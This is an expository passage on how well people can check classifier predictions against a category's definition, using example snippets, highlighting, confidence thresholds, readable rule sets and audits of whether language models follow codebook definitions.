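Thirty-three participants rated a simulated AI that labelled railway scenes as dangerous or not dangerous. Each label came with five image snippets that supposedly showed what the AI had recognised. Müller had chosen the snippets by hand to match the scene exactly or differ from it in a particular way. Participants rated how well the AI had done, from 0 to 100, and wrote a short label for what the snippets showed.

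| What the snippets showed | Average rating | Labels that mentioned people's relation to the tracks | Labels that mentioned the action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same relation to the tracks, same action | 62.8 | 94% | 56% |
| Same relation, mixed actions | 54.8 | 94% | 37% |
| Same relation, one wrong action | 56.6 | 96% | 35% |
| Mixed relations, same action | 39.9 | 87% | 37% |
| Only a surface feature, such as red clothing | 31.9 | 12% | 31% |

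Müller expected people to rate the mixed actions as highly as the exact match, because mixed actions suggest that the AI had learned what makes a scene dangerous. People rated them lower than the exact match, and no differently from snippets that all showed the same wrong action. Some people may not have noticed the actions. Others evidently noticed the variety and disliked it, since almost all comments about mixed snippets were complaints. They may have assumed that the AI was supposed to find the most similar pictures.

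Showing varied members of a category may not convey its scope. A designer who puts examples from the 1880s and the 1970s side by side wants viewers to conclude that the period doesn't matter, but they may conclude that the system is confused. Telling them that the examples differ on purpose might prevent this. Müller suggests explaining to participants why generalisation is desirable in an AI.

The participants were good at spotting the feature that mattered. Nearly all their labels for the first three kinds of snippets mentioned the tracks, and ratings fell sharply when the relation to the tracks varied. But they already knew that standing on a railway is dangerous, while someone who is unsure what mortality covers has no such knowledge to rely on. The participants were also rating an AI, not deciding what belongs in a category, so the study is only indirect evidence about scope.

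Müller proposes adding a phrase such as "being on tracks" to the pictures, since words can draw attention to what varied examples share. For a text category, each example would come with a reason, such as "set in 1975, so it counts" or "made in 1944 about 1944, so it doesn't". Nobody seems to have tested whether people check predictions better with examples and reasons together than with the examples alone or the written criteria alone. A useful test would include items that the wide and the narrow reading of the category get wrong, because all three kinds of help would probably do equally well on easy items.

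## Showing highlighted passages, confidence values and decision rules

Besides examples, a system can show the sentences that led to a prediction, the classifier's confidence in it, or the rules the classifier follows. All of these reflect criteria the classifier learned from labelled items, and those criteria may differ from the ones that define the category.

In the 2021 film study, for instance, the system wrongly labelled a film Crime and marked a sentence about an insurance agent as the most influential. Qu and colleagues think the word "agent" probably caused the error. The highlighting gives a viewer a good reason to reject this prediction. But she can't learn from it what a crime film is, and it would mislead her if she used it as a guide to the genre.

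### How sentence highlighting works

To decide what to highlight, Qu and colleagues added up the classifier's word weights for each sentence separately, as if the sentence were the entire summary. If p is the classifier's probability for the sentence, the strength of the colour is

max(0, p − 0.5) / 0.5

| Probability for the sentence | Strength | Level shown |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.30 / 0.5 = 0.60 | Third of five |
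| 0.55 | 0.05 / 0.5 = 0.10 | Lowest ("not influential") |
| 0.40 | 0 | Lowest ("not influential") |

The lowest level covers strengths from 0 to 0.20, so the display shows a sentence as influential only if its probability is above 0.60.

Participants watched a video that described sentences without highlighting as contributing no evidence, which was a simplification. An unhighlighted sentence at 0.55 leans slightly towards the genre. Another may be strong evidence against it, such as a line about a smartphone in a supposed period piece, but it looks the same as a sentence with no bearing on the genre. This kind of highlighting shows only evidence for inclusion, although someone who doubts a prediction is usually looking for a reason to exclude the item.

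Evidence for the genre can also go unhighlighted, because each sentence's score includes the constant b. Suppose b is −1, as it might be for a genre that most films don't belong to. A summary has three sentences with no words in common, and the word weights in each sentence add up to 0.6. Each sentence alone scores −1 + 0.6 = −0.4, which gives a probability of 0.40 and no colour. The whole summary scores −1 + 1.8 = 0.8, which gives 0.69. The film gets the genre, but none of its sentences are coloured to show why. This may be part of why people struggled with medical abstracts that had few highlighted sentences.

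### What confidence values and thresholds mean

A film's confidence value is 50% when the constant and the word weights add up to zero. This value means "unsure" because it is an estimate that the film is as likely to belong as not. A value near 0% means high confidence that the film does not belong, but someone unfamiliar with the scale could easily read "5%" as a weak guess that it does.

A threshold turns the probability into a decision. Whoever sets it decides how wide the category is in practice, as these invented scores for Period Piece show:

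| Film | Probability | Threshold 0.3 | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Victorian drama | 0.93 | In | In | In |
| Romance set in the 1920s | 0.74 | In | In | Out |
| Present-day story in a castle | 0.58 | In | In | Out |
| Recent film set in a 1970s disco | 0.46 | In | Out | Out |
| Present-day office comedy | 0.04 | Out | Out | Out |

The written definition is the same in every column, but the category has four members at the lowest threshold and one at the highest. No threshold classifies all five films correctly, because the castle story scores higher than the disco film, and any threshold low enough to include the disco film also includes the castle story. The classifier would have to learn different criteria to include only the disco film.

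A confidence value of 50% means the same thing wherever the threshold is set. If the threshold is 80%, a film at 79% is excluded from the category even though its confidence value indicates that it probably belongs. An interface that shows confidence values should therefore also show the threshold.

Confidence values were harder to use in the film study, where a prediction counted as right only if it got all of a film's two or three genres right. If the classifier gives three genres 70% each and its mistakes are independent, the chance that all three are right is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or 34%, even though the separate values look fairly safe. Participants saw a separate bar for each genre and had to combine the values in their heads.

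### What the displays changed in the film study

Each of the 200 participants judged ten films, half of them wrongly labelled, with each of four interfaces.

| Measure | Neither feature | Confidence values | Highlighting | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 57.7% | 57.7% | 60.4% | 62.2% |
| Yes rate | 73.3% | 74.3% | 69.7% | 71.0% |
| Precision | 55.9% | 55.3% | 58.1% | 59.7% |
| Recall | 81.0% | 82.0% | 80.0% | 83.1% |
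| Wrong predictions accepted | 66% | 67% | 59% | 59% |
| Understandability (1 to 7) | 3.92 | 4.78 | 5.59 | 5.53 |

(The share of wrong predictions accepted follows from the yes rate and recall.)

Confidence values alone didn't improve accuracy, but they made the predictions feel more understandable. Highlighting alone significantly lowered the yes rate but didn't significantly affect accuracy. Accuracy was significantly higher than with the plain interface only when participants had both confidence values and highlighting. Participants spent about 45 seconds on each film whichever interface they used.

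By the numbers in Qu and colleagues' study, people with both features accepted about 59% of the wrong predictions they were shown. Qu and colleagues write that people still accepted about 40% of false positives in the best case, but that figure is the share of people's acceptances that were wrong.

The features may work better together because confidence values suggest which genre to question and highlighting shows whether the evidence for it is sound. Consistent with this, participants used highlighting less evenly across a film's genres when they had confidence values, though the difference was small.

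The most interesting result for scope concerns films that the system had labeled Period Piece. People were right about these films 38.1% of the time without either feature, which is worse than chance, compared with 51.1% with highlighting and 51.9% with both. Qu and colleagues suggest that highlighting may have helped people understand the definition of a subtle genre.

Another possible explanation is that highlighting raised accuracy on Period Piece simply by making people reject more predictions. It made people accept fewer predictions in general, and the Period Piece classifier had an F1 score of only 0.25, so many of its predictions were probably wrong. Rejecting more of them would raise accuracy even if nobody understood the genre any better. Period Piece was also the only one of the 16 genres tested where the effect was significant at the 5% level, and about one in 16 would be by chance.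 Mystery, Fantasy and War Film showed the same pattern, which makes chance less likely but fits either explanation.

### Rules that people can read

Highlighting and confidence values explain one prediction at a time, so a user has to piece together the classifier's general criteria from many cases. Readable rules state them directly. Lakkaraju, Bach and Leskovec (2016), in *Interpretable Decision Sets*, present a way to learn if-then rules that people can read in any order. Three of the rules it learned from medical records are, in plain words:

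- If a patient has a respiratory illness, smokes and is at least 50, predict lung cancer.
- If a patient is at risk of depression and has had it before, predict depression.
- If a patient smokes, is at least 60 and has a body mass index above a set level, predict diabetes.

Suppose these were the only rules. A 55-year-old smoker with a respiratory illness and no history of depression would meet only the lung cancer rule. If she were 65 with a high body mass index, she would also meet the diabetes rule, and the system would use whichever rule had the higher F1 score on the training data. A healthy 30-year-old who doesn't smoke would meet none of the rules, so the system would assign a default label, the most common diagnosis in the training data.

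In Lakkaraju and colleagues' experiments, between 14% and 22% of cases needed the default label or the tie-break. To predict the labels of those cases, even a user who had memorised every rule would need to know how the system handles them.

Many older systems arrange their rules in a decision list, connected by "else if". One list learned from the same records has a third rule that predicts diabetes for people of at least 60 with a high body mass index. This rule applies only to people who match neither of the first two rules, about lung cancer and depression. A reader has to keep those rules in mind to understand the third, and each further rule adds to what the reader must remember.

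To build a decision set, the method first collects combinations of conditions that occur in at least 1% of the records. It then searches for the set of rules R with the highest value of

λ₁f₁(R) + λ₂f₂(R) + … + λ₇f₇(R)

The weights λ set how much each of seven goals matters. Two are to have few rules and to keep them short. Two more are to limit overlap between rules for the same class and between rules for different classes. The other three are to have at least one rule for every class, rules that cover few items wrongly, and a set that covers many items correctly. Finding the best set would take too long, but the search method guarantees an expected score of at least about two fifths of the best possible score.

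Having a rule for every class matters because it lets users see what each category covers. A competing decision list had no rule for two rare blood cancers, so it never predicted them and gave readers no conditions to inspect for either one.

Making the decision set readable reduced its accuracy somewhat. On the medical records, it scored 61.2 on a measure where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect. The best of the other methods scored 64.8, so none of the methods was good at this task.

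Lakkaraju and colleagues then tested whether people could understand the rules. Compared with decision lists, decision sets made people 17% more accurate and 22% faster at multiple-choice questions about where the boundaries between classes lay. People's written descriptions of the classes were also three times as accurate and 74% shorter with decision sets. With either format, people tended to write down the conditions in no particular order, which is correct for a decision set but wrong for a decision list, where the order matters.

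Answers in this test counted as correct if they matched the rules. Someone who wrote that lung cancer patients are smokers aged 50 or over with a respiratory illness would have been correct by this standard, even though non-smokers also get lung cancer. The test therefore shows only that people can learn a classifier's criteria from a decision set.

Even a readable rule may not be the whole reason for a prediction. *No silver bullet*, a paper on explaining interpretable models, defines a reason as a set of the item's features that guarantees the prediction and contains nothing unnecessary. The lung cancer rule alone doesn't guarantee a prediction of lung cancer for the 55-year-old smoker, because if she also met the depression rule, the tie-break might choose depression. If the tie-break does favor depression, the full reason for her prediction must include that she doesn't meet the depression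 rule, which a user can't learn from the lung cancer rule alone.

Displayed rules can differ more from a classifier's behavior when they only approximate it. Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues (2019) use small decision sets to approximate an existing classifier that is too complex to read. This gives people rules for classifiers that have none, but an individual prediction may not follow the rules on the screen. When a rule doesn't fit a prediction, a user can't tell whether the prediction is an exception or the approximation is poor.

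### Letting users correct the criteria

A user who spots a bad criterion may want to change it, not just reject one prediction. *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning* (Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues, 2015) describes EluciDebug, a program that lets users edit a classifier through its explanation. It looks like an email program and sorts messages about hockey and baseball. A chart shows every word the classifier uses, with one bar for each sport. Users can add or remove words, or drag a bar up or down to change how strongly a word counts towards that sport.

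The classifier estimates how likely a word is to appear in a hockey message as

(p + F) / (sum of p over all words + sum of F over all words)

F is the number of times the word occurs in the hockey messages labelled so far. The extra count p is normally 1 and prevents a word from getting a probability of zero. Users can change p by dragging a bar.

Suppose the labelled hockey messages contain 100 words in total, the vocabulary has 50 different words, and "stanley" (as in the Stanley Cup) occurs once. Its probability is (1 + 1) / (50 + 100), or 1.3%. If a user raises its p from 1 to 10, the probability becomes (10 + 1) / (59 + 100), or 6.9%, as if the messages contained nine more mentions. The program adjusts p as more labelled messages come in, so that new data doesn't outweigh her correction.

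Kulesza and colleagues gave 77 people half an hour to make the predictions as accurate as possible, starting from ten labelled messages. Forty used the full program, and the other 37 used a version without explanations, in which they could only label messages.

| Measure | Full program | Labelling only |
|---|---|---|
| Messages labelled (average) | 47 | 182 |
| F1 score | 0.85 | 0.77 |
| F1 score when the classifier uses every word | 0.87 | 0.94 |
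| Understanding of the classifier (out of 24) | 15.8 | 10.4 |

People with the full program removed an average of 7.4 of the classifier's ten initial words. Evidently, people who knew the sports found most of what the classifier had learned from ten messages wrong, or at least useless.

Correcting words gave better results with less labelling, but only while the classifier used a small set of words. When the researchers retrained the classifiers on every word in the labelled messages, the classifiers trained by people who had only labelled performed better, because those people had labelled almost four times as many messages. Correcting the criteria seems most valuable when labelled examples are scarce.

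The difference in understanding is also less clear than it looks, because people who had used the full program had a chart of the classifier's words during the test and the others did not. The gap was biggest for words with no obvious link to the topic, which the chart would have shown (6.8 points out of 8, compared with 2.8). Neither group did well on the other factor the classifier uses, the number of messages already in each folder. People with the full program averaged 1.8 points out of 8 on this, although the program had displayed it with each prediction.

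Everyone in this study could presumably tell hockey from baseball. But someone who thinks "mortality" means anything connected with death could use the same controls to give the word "death" more weight, which would build her mistake into the classifier. Kulesza and colleagues want such programs to always honour a user's corrections and make them easy to undo. Undoing a correction helps only if she realises she was wrong, so she still needs a definition from another source.

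### Criteria with names

Users can read the words a text classifier relies on, but an image classifier responds to pixels. A map of the important pixels may show a bright patch on an ambulance and leave the viewer to guess whether its colour, its shape or the red cross mattered. Balayn, Soilis and colleagues (2021), in *What do You Mean?*, add names to these patches with a system called SECA:

1. The system finds the pixels that mattered most for the classifier's predictions on a sample of images.
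2. Online workers draw boxes around these areas and name the objects and their attributes, such as "cross" and "blue".
3. The system merges different spellings and words with similar meanings.
4. It builds a table showing which named concepts appear in the important areas of each image.
5. It measures how strongly each concept goes with the predicted labels, from 0 (no association) to 1 (a perfect one). It can also test combinations, such as a vehicle with stripes but no flashing light.

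To test whether this finds real faults, Balayn and colleagues biased some classifiers on purpose. They trained one further on photographs of sharks, lobsters and tench (a freshwater fish), mostly against typical backgrounds. When the researchers named the concepts themselves, the system picked out water for sharks, grass and trees for tench, and plates for lobsters. Anyone who reads "plate" can see that the classifier has learned something about how people serve lobsters, which is not part of what makes an animal a lobster.

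Online workers also found the main biases, but their concepts matched the researchers' only moderately, with a precision of 0.48 and a recall of 0.61 for the most detailed names. Much of the mismatch came from word choice. For example, workers wrote "oyster" and "shrimp" where the researchers had written "shellfish". The merging step also made mistakes, such as grouping a lobster's antenna with words for network equipment.

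A concept's name doesn't show how the classifier uses it. Water had an association of 0.70 with the labels in the biased fish classifier, but also 0.60 in the version without the extra training. Sharks live in water, so neither figure shows whether the classifier would recognise a shark on a beach. Balayn and colleagues didn't test whether people judge predictions better when they see these names. SAEfarer likewise leaves analysts to interpret a text classifier's features after training.

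People can also approve the criteria during training. *Learning Interpretable Concept-Based Models with Human Feedback* (Lage and Doshi-Velez, 2020) describes a method for medical records, which contain thousands of narrow codes. A concept such as "anxiety" is a list of codes, and a patient has the concept if their record contains at least one of them. The user starts the list with one code, such as generalised anxiety. The system then proposes codes that would improve its predictions and that the user seems likely to accept, and it adds only those the user accepts. A logistic regression predicts the outcome from the finished concepts.

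Adding "other insomnia" to "anxiety" might make predictions of psychiatric outcomes more accurate, but the user should refuse because insomnia isn't anxiety. A method that optimized only for accuracy would add the code and keep the name, misleading anyone who later read "anxiety" on the screen about what the classifier was counting. Lage and Doshi-Velez simulated the user's answers in their experiments, so they haven't shown that real clinicians would catch such cases, especially after reviewing many proposals.

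The user also approves only what goes into each concept. The classifier still learns from the data how much each concept counts and in which direction. Asthma was a clear concept in the pneumonia records, yet the model learned to treat it as a sign of lower risk.

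## Testing whether a classifier applies the definition it displays

Users who know what a concept means, or who have read a category's displayed definition, still don't know how the classifier uses either one. For example, someone who reads that Period Piece excludes films made during the era they show will probably assume that the classifier checks each film's release date. Whether it does depends first on how the definition is connected to the classifier.

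### Three connections between a definition and a classifier

A designer may add the definition after the classifier is built, as a description. For example, she might look up "mortality" and put NLM's one-line definition next to the output of a word-weight classifier. The predictions would stay the same if she replaced it with the definition of "surgery".

The people who labelled the training data may instead have used the definition, in which case it reaches the classifier only through their labels. Labellers can misread a definition or disagree about it, and even perfect labels don't guarantee that the classifier learns the rule. The film classifiers were given only plot summaries, which normally leave out the release date. A drama about wartime London made in 1944 and one made in 2014 can have nearly identical summaries, so such a classifier can't apply the exclusion criterion, even if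 the labellers applied it carefully.

A language model can also take the definition as input each time it classifies something. This suits moderation, because a website can rewrite its policy without relabelling thousands of posts. But the model may apply the meaning of "toxic" it learned in training instead of the definition it is given.

Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez (2026), in *On the Limits of LLM Adaptability*, tested whether nine models, including GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3, apply the definitions they are given to posts from social media, games, news sites and forums. The datasets define toxicity differently: in gaming chat it can mean any disruptive behaviour, while a hate-speech policy requires an attack on someone's identity. The models first classified posts with only the name of the task. Written definitions, examples and automatically refined instructions then corrected only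 34.8% of their mistakes, and mistakes made with high confidence were especially hard to correct.

The researchers also deliberately gave the models the wrong policy, such as a hate-speech definition for gaming chat. The models' predictions changed, but their stated confidence didn't fall. A moderator who sees "95%" beside a removed post therefore can't tell from that figure whether the model is applying a policy meant for another site.

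A model may appear to follow a displayed definition partly because its existing definition is similar. Casanova and colleagues asked each model to explain toxicity in its own words and compared the answer with each dataset's definition. Models with closer answers tended to be more accurate on that dataset (a correlation of 0.41 over 54 combinations of model and dataset, after allowing for differences between datasets). A model whose definition of toxicity already matches a site's policy will therefore seem to follow that policy well, but this may no longer hold once the site changes the policy.

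A model can also follow a definition exactly and still make errors because the definition is incomplete. *What is a protest anyway?* (2025), by Andrew Halterman and Katherine Keith, distinguishes these errors from errors in applying a definition. A more accurate model makes fewer application errors, but that doesn't fix gaps in the definition. A user who checks the model's predictions against the same incomplete definition may well agree with its mistakes.

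### Attaching definitions to the wrong labels

High accuracy doesn't show codebook adherence, which means that the model actually applies the definitions it has in front of it. If a codebook defines a march and the model labels a march MARCH, the model may have applied the definition, or it may have relied on what it already associates with the word. Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*, separated these possibilities by making the name and the definition disagree. With two categories, and definitions simplified here for illustration, their audit works like this:

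1. Start with a codebook that defines MARCH as a crowd moving along a route and RALLY as a crowd gathering in one place.
2. Exchange the two labels but leave the wording of the definitions alone. RALLY now has the definition about moving along a route.
3. Give the model this codebook and a news report that people originally labelled MARCH, say about 300 teachers who walked from the station to the town hall.
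4. Compare the answer with both targets. RALLY follows the definition, and MARCH keeps the original label. Any other valid label, such as PROTEST, does neither.

In the real audit, Mishra and colleagues moved every definition to a different label, though two labels did not necessarily swap definitions with each other. They used ten rearrangements on 1,000 documents from each of three datasets: news reports of protests in the United States, reports of political violence in Pakistan, and sentences from party manifestos. They mainly tested Mistral-7B, a small open-weight model, meaning anyone can download and run it.

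| Dataset | Categories | Followed the definition | Kept the original label | Gave another label | Unusable answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protests | 8 | 10.8% | 55.8% | 32.4% | 1.1% |
| Political violence | 12 | 12.9% | 20.9% | 65.3% | 0.9% |
| Manifestos | 49 | 3.2% | 30.3% | 57.9% | 8.6% |

Picking labels at random would match the moved definition 12.5%, 8.3% and 2.0% of the time. Mistral-7B's adherence to the definitions is near these rates on every dataset.

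The misplaced definitions evidently changed the model's answers on the violence reports, but didn't lead it to the right label. Its F1 score was about 0.55 with the ordinary codebook, but with the rearranged one it gave the original label only 21% of the time. These are different measures, but that can't account for such a large drop. On the protest reports, the ordinary F1 score was about 0.64 and the model gave the original label 56% of the time with the rearranged codebook, so the definitions seem to have mattered much less.

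Mishra and colleagues suggest that informative names such as "rally" and "march" may explain this. Another of their experiments, which supports the idea, swapped only the definitions of PROTEST and RALLY and added similar news reports with their original labels to the instructions. Mistral-7B's F1 score against the swapped definitions was 0.22 with the familiar names and 0.48 with neutral identifiers.

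### Fine-tuning and examples

A developer who wants better predictions may fine-tune the model, which means training it further on labelled examples. Mishra and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B separately on each dataset. Performance with the ordinary codebook improved in all six cases. When they repeated the audit, agreement with the original labels had also risen in all six, by 4.6 to 29.4 percentage points.

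Adherence to the definitions didn't reliably improve. It fell by 3 to 4 points on the protest reports for both models and rose by 2 points for Llama on the manifestos. In the other three cases the change was too small to distinguish from zero. One would expect this if the training examples always carried the original labels, since a model can then learn to reproduce those labels without using the definitions. A fine-tuned classifier may therefore predict better while following its displayed definition no more closely than before.

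Another common way to improve accuracy is to find training texts similar to the new one and include them, with their labels, in the model's instructions. On the violence reports and the manifestos, a simple vote among those texts' labels achieved 74% to 93% of the improvement without any language model. Much of the benefit apparently comes from copying the labels of similar texts.

A classifier can also follow its examples instead of its definitions. When Mishra and colleagues moved every definition to a different label but left the old labels on the examples, Mistral-7B's F1 score, measured against the new definitions, was between 0.02 and 0.03. After they relabelled the examples to match, it rose to between 0.49 and 0.70. If someone revises a category's definition but not its stored examples, users may see the new definition while the classifier still applies the old one.

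### Larger models and less obvious changes

These results come from fairly small models. Mishra and colleagues also tested Llama-3.3-70B, which has about ten times as many parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), but on only 200 documents per dataset and with a single rearrangement. It followed the definition in 24.5% of cases for both the protest and the violence reports, compared with 16.5% and 6% for Mistral-7B on the same documents. It also kept the original label more often, and it never followed the definition on the manifestos. Size helped somewhat, but this model is only mid-sized, and the strongest models of 2026 may behave differently. Nobody seems to have published the same audit for them.

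A careful person might fail the audit too. An annotator who found a march defined as a crowd standing in one place would suspect that somebody had mixed up the entries, and might sensibly label the march MARCH. Mohammadi, Vedula and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Adhere to Label Definitions?*, saw something similar when they gave GPT-4 plainly wrong definitions. The task was to say how two sentences relate, and one definition described "contradiction" as a case where the second sentence must be true if the first is. GPT-4 declined to answer, but the three smaller models in the study answered anyway.

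The same study also made a subtler, more revealing change to the definition of "entailment". The label normally means that the second sentence must be true if the first is, while "neutral" means that it might be. The altered definition required only that the second sentence could be true. Many neutral pairs would then count as entailment, so a model that applied the new wording should agree less often with the original labels. GPT-4's agreement was 0.83 with either wording, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The model may have treated the new wording as a mistake and applied the usual definition anyway, which helps if the wording is a typo but not if it is a change of policy. On hate speech, however, slightly wrong definitions lowered GPT-4's agreement from 0.44 to 0.36.

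Definitions help when they agree with their labels. *When Better Codebooks Are Not Enough* (He, Brandt and colleagues, 2026) tested how well four small models identify what one political actor did to another. An activist's hunger strike against the security forces, for example, belongs under THREATEN when the activist announces it, PROTEST when the activist holds it, and YIELD when the activist ends it after negotiations. The average F1 score was 0.457 with the label names alone, 0.574 with short definitions, and 0.633 with examples and rules for difficult cases.

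He and colleagues then reversed the order of the codebook's entries without changing their wording, and 21.2% of the predictions on a sample of 312 texts changed. Accuracy barely changed (61.9% before, 62.5% after), so an overall score would have hidden the effect. A prediction can therefore depend on where a definition appears in a list the user may never see.

They also swapped labels between definitions, and the models did very badly, with F1 scores between 0.06 and 0.19. But some of the instructions and definitions still used the old label names, which gave the models contradictory directions, so this result is weaker evidence about adherence than the result of changing the order.

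### The boundary test

Swapping definitions changes the categories' names but not which items belong together. The teachers' walk still belongs with the other marches. People who maintain a category usually want to make a different kind of change, such as adding one exclusion criterion, and have the classifier apply it. A model might be able to do this even if it fails the audit, or be unable to even if it passes.

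In *Codebook LLMs*, Halterman and Keith (2024) came close to testing whether a classifier applies the definition it displays. They tested models with and without two additions: a note saying that the category doesn't apply if the document discusses an elephant, and a sentence in the document supporting elephants. The additions should make a model reject the category only when both are present. Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B did poorly across the four combinations.

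The models may have ignored the note because elephants have nothing to do with political violence, but models also failed to apply ordinary criteria. Mistral-7B suggested a welfare state support category for a manifesto sentence about education funding, although the category's entry says "This category excludes education." In another case, the model answered RALLY for a news report that had the word "rally" in its first sentence but matched the definition of DEMONSTRATION.

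A better boundary test would use a criterion that somebody might really change. Halterman and Keith mention one. The Crowd Counting Consortium, which records protests in the United States, includes rallies in support of a person or issue, while another coding scheme, CAMEO, excludes gatherings in support of a person or policy from its protest category. The test could run as follows:

1. Collect 200 reports that the classifier puts under PROTEST when the definition includes supportive gatherings. Suppose that 40 describe such gatherings and 160 describe protests against something.
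2. Have people who know both rules confirm which reports belong in which group.
3. Add a sentence to the definition that excludes gatherings in support of a person or policy. Change nothing else.
4. Run the classifier again and count the changes in each group separately.

Three language models might produce these results (the numbers are invented):

| Model | Supportive gatherings that left the category | Other reports that left the category |
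|---|---|---|
| A | 36 of 40 | 4 of 160 |
| B | 2 of 40 | 3 of 160 |
| C | 35 of 40 | 70 of 160 |

Model A applies the new rule fairly well, while Model B doesn't apply it. Model C removes nearly all the supportive gatherings, but it also removes many reports that the rule doesn't cover, as though the extra sentence had made the model stricter overall. Counting only the 40 affected reports would make C look as good as A.

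Some predictions may change for reasons unrelated to the criterion, as they did when He and colleagues reversed their codebook. The tester should also run a version that rewords the definition without changing its meaning, and compare how many predictions change under each version. Deleting the exclusion again should return the 40 reports to the category.

Casanova and colleagues changed models' predictions by replacing the policies, so the test may work for language models. But they replaced whole definitions, which changes several criteria at once and makes it hard to tell whether a model reclassified the right posts for the right reason.

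Editing the displayed definition does not change the output of a classifier that never reads it. The tester can instead change the items, for example by writing pairs of reports that are identical except that the crowd supports the mayor in one and opposes her in the other. If the classifier labels both reports correctly, its behaviour matches the definition on that point, though the definition may not have influenced it.

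### Telling users about the training data

Users can't run these tests themselves, but a system could at least show them where its labels came from. Anik and Bunt (2021) designed screens for this in *Data-Centric Explanations*. The screens describe how the data was collected and labelled, whom it covers, what it is suitable for and what problems it has.

Twenty-seven people read such explanations for four imagined systems. Two of these, one that recommends bail decisions and one that recognises facial expressions, had obvious faults in their data, such as small samples and lopsided demographics. People trusted these two less (a median score of 26.5, against 31 for the others, on a scale from 6 to 42) and judged them less fair. This suggests that users, including those with no background in machine learning, can read information about data and adjust their trust to it. But everyone saw the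 explanations, so the study had no comparison group, and nobody had to judge whether a prediction was right.

Participants paid most attention to demographics, which 18 of them called the most influential part. About half singled out the information on collection, which included labelling. According to the screen for the facial-expression system, an operator had chosen each label by looking at the face and the context of the photograph. A user learns from this that "angry" means somebody thought the person looked angry, but doesn't learn what instructions the operator had.

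To connect a displayed definition with the training data, the explanation would also have to include the version of the definition the labellers used and how often they agreed. It should mention any information they had that the classifier isn't given, such as a film's release date. Even then, it would describe only the labels, and the classifier might have learned to predict them in a way that doesn't follow the definition.

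### Descriptions of features inside a network

Researchers who study the inside of language models face a similar problem. They split a model's internal activity into features, as SAEfarer does, and because there are thousands of features, they use another language model to describe each one. If a feature responds to "integral", "derivative" and "algebra", the description will probably be "mathematics". Nobody defined the feature beforehand, so the description has to fit its behaviour, whereas a classifier is normally expected to follow its definition.

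Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *DECODE*, present a tool for finding out why a description doesn't fit a feature. Sometimes a better description would fix the problem. For example, a feature that responds to "freind", "adress" and "recieve" detects misspellings, but a description based on the words' meanings would miss this. In other cases the feature responds to examples that have nothing in common, so no description could be right.

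The most misleading features look coherent but have arbitrary exceptions. For example, a feature might respond to most mathematical terms but not to a few, because a different feature covers them. The description "mathematics" fits every example a reader sees, and the exceptions work like unwritten exclusion criteria. Researchers cannot see this fault when they look at one feature alone, so the tool lets them compare similar features side by side.

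The descriptions are hard to check because language models usually both write and score them. DECODE collects descriptions from three language models, along with three kinds of score, and directs human experts to the features most worth inspecting. The researchers treat agreement among the models as evidence for a description, but acknowledge that it may come from shared biases.

A designer could use the same approach to describe a classifier. A language model that read everything a weak classifier had filed under mortality might describe it as "articles that mention death". That would be a fair description of the classifier but a bad definition of the topic, and a user who mistook it for the definition would accept the article about suicide survivors.

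### What a user may infer

The proper definition on the screen gives her good grounds for rejecting that article. Those grounds concern whether the article fits the category, so they are just as good if the classifier was never given a definition.

A correct label beside a definition, however, doesn't show that the classifier used the definition to reach it, so the user has little reason to expect that the classifier will label the next difficult article correctly. She also can't learn from the definition why the classifier made a mistake. She might suppose that it had misjudged whether the interviews were statistical, when it had only added up the weights of words such as "death".

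When a language model's explanation repeats the definition's wording, it can be harder to see whether the model applied the definition. In one of Halterman and Keith's examples, Mistral-7B's explanation for the label "violent political demonstration" repeated the codebook's phrase about the mobilisation of crowds in response to a political event. They warn that such explanations don't always reflect how a model reached its answer. In the terms Balog and colleagues use for recommenders, this explanation is a justification, which may or may not be transparent.

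An interface can prevent some of these mistaken inferences by stating whether the classifier uses the definition. Beside a word-weight classifier, it could say, "This definition describes the topic, but the classifier does not use it." For a language model that had passed a boundary test, it could say, "This definition is part of the model's input. When we changed it to exclude supportive rallies, the model removed 36 of 40 reports of such rallies and 4 of 160 other reports." The second message gives a user some reason to rely on the model for supportive rallies, but she would still have to check how it handles any untested rule.

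## How much these tools improve people's judgement

Knowing whether a classifier uses its displayed definition helps a user decide how far to trust it in general, but she still has to judge each prediction. Researchers have tried many kinds of explanation to help people do this, and most have made little difference. Fok and Weld (2023) argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that this is because an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that the person can use it to verify the answer.

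### The maze

The main example is a maze. An AI answers whether a route exists from the entrance to the exit, and a person decides whether to accept the answer. If she sees only "yes", she must either trust the AI or solve the maze herself. If the AI also draws a route, she can follow it and check whether it crosses a wall.

Suppose an AI suggests a route through a maze. A person can check the route by following it, which takes much less time than finding one. She can accept the route if it is valid and solve the maze herself if it isn't. She and the AI may then do better together than either would alone, even if the AI makes more mistakes than she does. Researchers call this complementary performance.

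A valid route proves that a maze has a solution, but a route that passes through a wall doesn't prove that it has none. Fok and Weld expect a route to one exit to be of little use when the question is which of three exits is nearest, because the person needs to compare it with routes to the other two.

Highlighting also helps people check an AI's answer when the highlighted text is enough to settle the question. A highlighted sentence from a trusted source saying that Einstein was born in Ulm is enough to show where he was born. In another of their examples, an AI labels a film review positive and highlights its praise for the special effects. The praise is real evidence for the label, but the label is wrong because the reviewer goes on to call the film terrible.

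Fok and Weld sorted earlier experiments by whether the explanations allowed verification. Their table has 29 rows, drawn from 25 papers:

| Could people verify the answer? | Rows | Did people and AI together beat both alone? |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 5 | Yes |
| No | 3 | Yes, but they also did so with only the AI's answers and confidence values |
| No | 21 | No |

The five successes involved mazes, trivia, questions answered from Wikipedia, and two sets of multiple-choice questions with an interactive AI. The 21 failures included experiments on detecting toxic comments and fake reviews, as well as the apartment-price experiment that Wortman Vaughan and Wallach describe.

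This pattern is weaker evidence than it looks. Fok and Weld decided which explanations allowed verification after the experiments' results were published. The five successes also involved puzzles or questions with definite answers, whereas many of the failures involved predictions about people, such as whether a defendant would reoffend. The kind of task may therefore explain the difference just as well as the kind of explanation.

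### The standard and the evidence

Fok and Weld point out that anyone checking a route through a maze must already know what makes a route valid. Almost everyone knows this, but many people who check a classifier don't know what belongs in its category.

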